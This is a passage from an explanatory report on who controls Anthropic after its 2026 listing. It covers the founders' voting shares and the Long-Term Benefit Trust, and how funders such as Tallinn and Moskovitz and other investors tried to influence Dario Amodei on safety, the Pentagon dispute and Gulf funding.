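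| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Class F was new, and until the listing Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. Years of stock sales had reduced them to a small minority. Amodei owned roughly 2% of the company, one of the lowest figures for any founder and chief executive at a listing in recent decades, Weinberg and Pau report. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its existing stockholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The investors therefore seem to have agreed to hold a permanent minority of the votes, presumably because they cared more about a listing that would let them sell their shares.

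The founders' share of Anthropic's ownership differs from their share of control. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into a fund for charitable giving, about 5% of the company according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That implies about 17 billion shares in total. The seven founders own about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion together, which is just under 10%. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gives a similar total of 1.69 billion. On the final prospectus's narrower count of 13.2 billion shares outstanding, the founders own nearly 13%, before any sales they made at the listing.

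The founders could own far fewer shares and keep the same voting control. Each founder remains a member of the Founder LLC by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. That is about 4.8 million shares each, or 34 million for all seven, roughly 0.25% of the shares outstanding. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their stock to charity. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, but the founders could honour them in full and still control 50.1% of the vote.

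Any four of seven people can decide how the Class F share votes. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not one of them, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out.

If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If the Class A stockholders vote 60% to 40% in favour, the Class F votes also split 60% to 40%, and the merger passes. The public stockholders can therefore decide the matter only when fewer than four founders vote the same way.

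Sales of Class N stock don't weaken the founders' control either. The shares gain votes when an outsider buys them, but those votes come out of the 49.9% that Class A holders share, so the sale reduces the other Class A holders' influence.

Amodei also votes some shares he doesn't own. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits, in which two charities authorise him to vote their Anthropic stock and give up the right to withdraw that permission. These votes make no difference while the Class F share settles the outcome, but they would matter if the founders deadlocked or after the Class F share expired.

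It expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the Founder LLC for 90 days. The directors would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a republished Reuters article. Only a third of the seats would be up for election each year, an arrangement companies have used to slow hostile takeovers. The trust's share has no expiry date, so even a buyer of all the Class A stock could not elect a majority of the board.

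### How the founders could overrule the trust

The founders' 50.1% does not let them replace the trust's directors, and they can't abolish the trust alone. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that they can overrule it with the employees' help. Employees would presumably vote through their Class E stock, which carries votes on certain protections in the company's structure. According to Rijo, an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the stock, so a rival can't acquire these votes by hiring people away.

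In 2024, the people who could override the trust included the holders of voting preferred stock, among them the early funders. If Mowshowitz is right, that power now belongs to the founders and Anthropic's employees, and the founders would need employees' votes to use it. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote when they forced Altman's return, but Anthropic's would have one in a dispute between the founders and the trust. Employees often admire the people who hired them, and most would not welcome a fight that cut the value of their shares, but they could still side with the trust if they thought the founders had become reckless.

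### Is founder control good for safety?

Anthropic justifies the arrangement by arguing that stockholders who want quick returns might punish decisions that are good for safety. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and has chosen not to build image and video generators so it can use its computing power for research and safety. An ordinary company's stockholders could replace directors who kept making such choices. Anthropic warns buyers of its Class A stock that the company's structure may lead to decisions that hurt them financially.

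Some evidence suggests that founder control need not be bad for stockholders. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies are better placed to demand extra votes. Stock returns are also weak evidence about safety.

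The founders are equally protected from stockholders who want more caution, which weakens the argument. Reuters gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. For years the company resisted stockholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. If Anthropic's founders became careless, an investor with Class A shares could object but could not outvote them. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, likewise objects that the judgments of so few people on safety and acceptable use may shape Claude for years.

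The trust is supposed to guard against this, and its independence depends heavily on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for the job was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they could respond to a bad release only by giving advice or changing directors.

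Mowshowitz accepts that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The list of trustees supports this view. Anthropic names AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust, yet none of the four trustees made their career in that field. Paul Christiano, a founding trustee who did, left in April 2024. Bernanke and Shah have plenty of experience running large institutions, which is useful for choosing directors but less useful for deciding whether Anthropic's own researchers are wrong about a model's dangers. An independent trust would matter most for that kind of decision.

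## What have funders asked of Anthropic's leaders, and what happened?

Two of Anthropic's first funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, now say that AI companies are moving too fast. Several later investors have the opposite complaint, that Dario Amodei talks too much about danger, asks for too much regulation and handles the government badly. No single funder has had enough votes to settle such questions, so all of them have had to rely on persuasion. Much of that happens in private, so it is easier to find out what funders wanted than whether Anthropic's leaders listened.

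### The early funders' access to the board

Amodei approached Tallinn himself while looking for investors in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's Russian-language article *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). Tallinn had already funded AI safety work for years. Amodei probably expected to agree with him on most things, so it is unsurprising that they had no known early quarrel.

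Luke Muehlhauser had more formal power than anyone else connected with these funders. He worked for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. He was a voting director of Anthropic in its early years and left in May 2024, when Jay Kreps joined as the first director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Muehlhauser was on the board in 2023, when Anthropic changed its charter to give the trust its powers. Delaware law requires directors to approve such a change, so he presumably voted on it. That would be the clearest case of someone connected with the early funders helping to decide how Anthropic is run, but there is no sign that the founders needed persuading.

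Moskovitz had access to Anthropic's board but no vote. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) includes an excerpt from a November 19 *New York Times* article reporting that he served as a board observer. Neither he nor Anthropic appears to have disclosed when he held the role or what he said in meetings. Tallinn's formal role, if any, is less clear.

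Some of the funders' access to Anthropic's leaders came through personal relationships. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, in 2017, according to *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of The Information's profile of Dario Amodei. As her husband, Karnofsky hardly needs an observer's seat to make his views known. But when Camilla Clark, then Dario Amodei's girlfriend and now his wife, discussed either working at Anthropic or raising a fund to invest in it, the other co-founders turned down both ideas because of the relationship.

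### What Tallinn and Moskovitz want now

Tallinn has said he invested in AI companies partly to displace investors who would care less about safety. This argument works best for a small company that needs a limited amount of money. In 2021, Tallinn's investment reduced the amount Anthropic had to take from people with other priorities. Anthropic has since raised so much from so many investors that his money can no longer be keeping anyone else's out. Any influence he gained had to come from investing early and from the founders' respect for him.

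He had doubts about the company long before its listing. In a 2023 interview he praised Anthropic for taking safety more seriously than other developers but was not sure that it, or anyone, should be building such dangerous technology.

By December 2026 Tallinn had gone much further, telling the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people failed to keep AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He argues that AI now helps build more capable AI, so its abilities grow exponentially, and that no government has understood where this leads. He wants a moratorium on training new models. People could keep using existing ones while preparing to take the next steps more cautiously, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026).

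Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first backers, also said it was a step in the right direction that the Trump administration had recently stopped the public release of one of the company's most advanced models. He appealed to governments rather than to Amodei, which suggests that he does not expect a single company to stop by itself, or at least does not think that would be enough.

The BBC noted that some critics dismiss such warnings as advertising, or as an attempt by the largest developers to protect their lead. The advertising charge seems weak in Tallinn's case. Forbes counts him as a billionaire because of Anthropic, which investors value largely for models it has yet to build, so a moratorium could reduce his wealth. The other charge is harder to dismiss. A moratorium that let companies keep selling their current models would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began, and Anthropic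 would be one of the main beneficiaries. That doesn't show Tallinn is insincere, and he made the same kind of argument when he had much less money at stake.

As Anthropic went public, Moskovitz told the *Times* that it and everyone else at the frontier should "slow down and stop racing". "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said. He had earlier given money to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business. He is also the largest funder of non-profits that work on AI safety.

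In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, which would now be worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the *Times* that they did this to avoid profiting personally from selling the stock, and declined to name the organisation. The transfer makes it harder to accuse Moskovitz of talking up his own investment, but it does not remove every financial interest, since the non-profit can give away more money if Anthropic does well. Because the organisation is anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether it has any votes in Anthropic or how it would use them.

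### How far Amodei agrees with them

Fortune reported on September 12, 2026, that Amodei had also called for slowing the race to superintelligence and had given outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. In November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what a law might contain. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block training that it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

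The waiting period targets the process that worries Tallinn, in which each model speeds up work on its successor, but its effect would be very different from that of his moratorium. A hypothetical laboratory might produce a much stronger model every six months. If it did no other useful work during a 90-day wait, each model would take nine months, and it would produce four in three years instead of six. In practice it could keep working with its older models, so the delay would be shorter. Under Tallinn's moratorium, it would produce no new models until somebody lifted the ban.

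Anthropic's leaders also have firm views on how to limit training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in early December, just before Tallinn's interview. According to Dina, Kaplan accepted that the measure is useful but argued that it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches skills such as coding. A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and a cap on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. These are reasonable objections to one kind of limit, but they don't answer Tallinn, whose moratorium would cover both stages.

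All three men think that AI is advancing too quickly for society to manage. Tallinn wants training to stop, Moskovitz wants companies to slow down but has not publicly given a detailed plan, and Amodei wants a law that lets training continue under supervision. The funders' statements are little evidence that they influenced Amodei, because both the *Times* statement and the BBC interview came after his September call, and he held similar fears before he had any investors. In November 2017, while still at OpenAI, he warned a national security audience in Washington that new AI systems might run too fast for people to supervise or even understand, according to 凤凰网. Moskovitz may have pressed the point in private, but Amodei's earlier views are enough to explain why they agree.

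Anthropic has not given way where they disagree. It went on training new models, and its listing brought in far more money to spend on computing power than the early funders provided. Amodei usually defends this by saying that having a careful company at the frontier is better than leaving it to careless ones. Moskovitz's complaint about "racing" is that a company reasoning this way can always justify its next model as long as a rival is close behind.

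### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, investors had a more immediate worry about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a "supply-chain risk", which would have prevented many military suppliers from doing business with it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*.

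Reports that investors pushed for a settlement are broadly right, but they don't show that investors as a group asked Amodei to give up his limits. ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* describes investors who wanted above all to help Anthropic avoid the designation, because it could badly damage sales to businesses. One person briefed on the matter called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem", which criticizes Amodei's manner more than his limits. Other investors thought he could no longer be seen to capitulate, since that would alienate employees and the customers who had come to Claude because of his stand.

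Anthropic's investors disagreed about its standoff with the Pentagon, so Amodei could have found one to support almost any decision. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, found investors with opposite views. Fortune's *Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* (2026) likewise reports that six investors did not agree with one another.

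Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, declined to take Anthropic's side, according to Semafor, which cited anonymous sources. Amazon's support might have mattered most, because it is an owner and supplier of Anthropic and has influence in Washington. It also had a strong interest in Anthropic's survival, because Anthropic is the largest user of its Trainium chips. Several other investors stayed silent. One feared that speaking up would inflame the administration, and another said Anthropic had asked it to stay silent.

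Amodei told investors in early March that Anthropic would "continue to work to figure out a solution". Later that week he published an apology for the tone of a leaked internal memo in which, according to Fortune, he had called OpenAI's staff "gullible". But he kept the limits, and the government carried out its threat. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using Claude and cancelled a $200 million contract, and Anthropic sued (Minevich, 2026, *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*).

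Investors might plausibly claim credit only for Amodei's apology, which was conciliatory and came within days of his conversation with them. But no report traces it to an investor's request, and apologizing also made sense for anyone who still hoped for a deal, as Amodei said he did. On the substance, he did what he had said he would do, and the designation that investors had hoped to avoid went ahead. 凤凰网 reports that some investors later complained anonymously that he ignored even experienced technology executives on the Pentagon dispute and on the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models. The complaints come from people who lost an argument, but they are consistent with the events.

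The commercial damage was smaller than many had feared. In late March, insiders quoted in Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) expected a lasting designation to cost tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years. Anthropic was worth $380 billion at the time and more than three times as much at its listing in November. Its October prospectus still listed the dispute with the Pentagon as a risk, Fortune reported. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, but there is little sign so far of the severe blow to business sales that some investors expected.

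### Money from the Gulf

In the summer of 2025, Amodei told employees in a memo obtained by *Wired* that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although he expected this to enrich dictators. He had previously argued against helping authoritarian governments gain power through AI, and his executives had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's shares in Anthropic in 2024. He now thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without the region's vast capital. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* quotes him as writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is, unfortunately, a difficult principle for a business.

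Amodei wanted purely financial investments that gave the Gulf states no control. He still opposed building large AI data centres there, because those would put the technology within their governments' reach. But he wrote that an investor who may also join the next round has some soft power, because the company will not want to offend it. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and refusing if the investors asked for them.

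The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, took part in the funding round Anthropic announced that September, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX helped lead another in February 2026. There is no public evidence that either asked for anything beyond shares. An Abu Dhabi buyer had already bought some of FTX's shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic received nothing from that sale, whereas in these rounds it was raising money for itself.

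This is the clearest case here of the need for funding changing what Anthropic's leaders did, and the evidence is Amodei's own explanation. Computing power had become so expensive that he revised a principle before he had taken the Gulf's money, without any investor having to demand it. Looking only for instructions from investors would miss this kind of influence.

### Investors who wanted fewer warnings

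Several people have complained that Amodei frightens people. At a meeting with investors and advisers in early 2026, a director suggested a publicity campaign like those Microsoft and Facebook ran in their boom years, to promote AI's benefits in areas such as drug discovery. Amodei refused, according to The Information, saying that "the stakes here are more existential". In July, during the football World Cup, Anthropic instead ran a television advertisement that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones. A fund manager who met the company before its listing wanted Amodei to stop scaring everyone, and some existing investors complained privately that his support for stricter regulation was hurting Anthropic and the whole industry.

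Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic shareholder who co-founded the data company Palantir and runs the investment firm 8VC, made the complaint about regulation publicly. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he told a Reuters conference in Austin in September 2026 that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing for was "very dangerous" and could lead to an "oligopoly" that controlled government policy. He particularly objected to people close to the two companies paying outside groups to campaign for stricter rules. He also said he was proud of his investment and found it hard to second-guess a company that had performed so well.

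Anthropic does fund such a group, Public First Action. Its head, Brad Carson, a former congressman, had advised Amodei to give anonymously and warned him that the process would be messy, but Amodei insisted on using Anthropic's name. That makes it unlikely that he would change his position to avoid embarrassment. It does not answer Lonsdale's argument, because rules can favour large companies even if their sponsors are open about wanting them. Two months after Lonsdale's speech, Amodei proposed the legislation on frontier models, which would give the government more power over AI companies than anything Lonsdale had complained of. Lonsdale's last remark, that he had no wish to sell, may explain why his criticism carried so little weight, since investors rarely punish someone who is making them a great deal of money.

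Investors also disagreed about whether the warnings were bad for business. In September, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quoted one who welcomed the attention the warnings brought before a listing. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, called investors' views "all over the map" and reported a fear that talk of doom might encourage the White House to take a stake in the company. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of the brokerage Siebert, worried less about human extinction than about security failures that would cost money. Amodei made his call for a slowdown two days after that article. The October prospectus listed the end of humanity among its risk factors, but investors still bought the shares in the largest listing ever.

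Eric Ries, an entrepreneur and investor who has advised Amodei on corporate governance, expects the leaders to find shareholders harder to ignore. He told The Information that a company that needs expensive chips and data centres has to keep investors content to keep raising money. The real question, he said, is what happens once the share price falls. The money from the listing delays that test, though perhaps not for long, given how much Anthropic has already promised to pay its suppliers.
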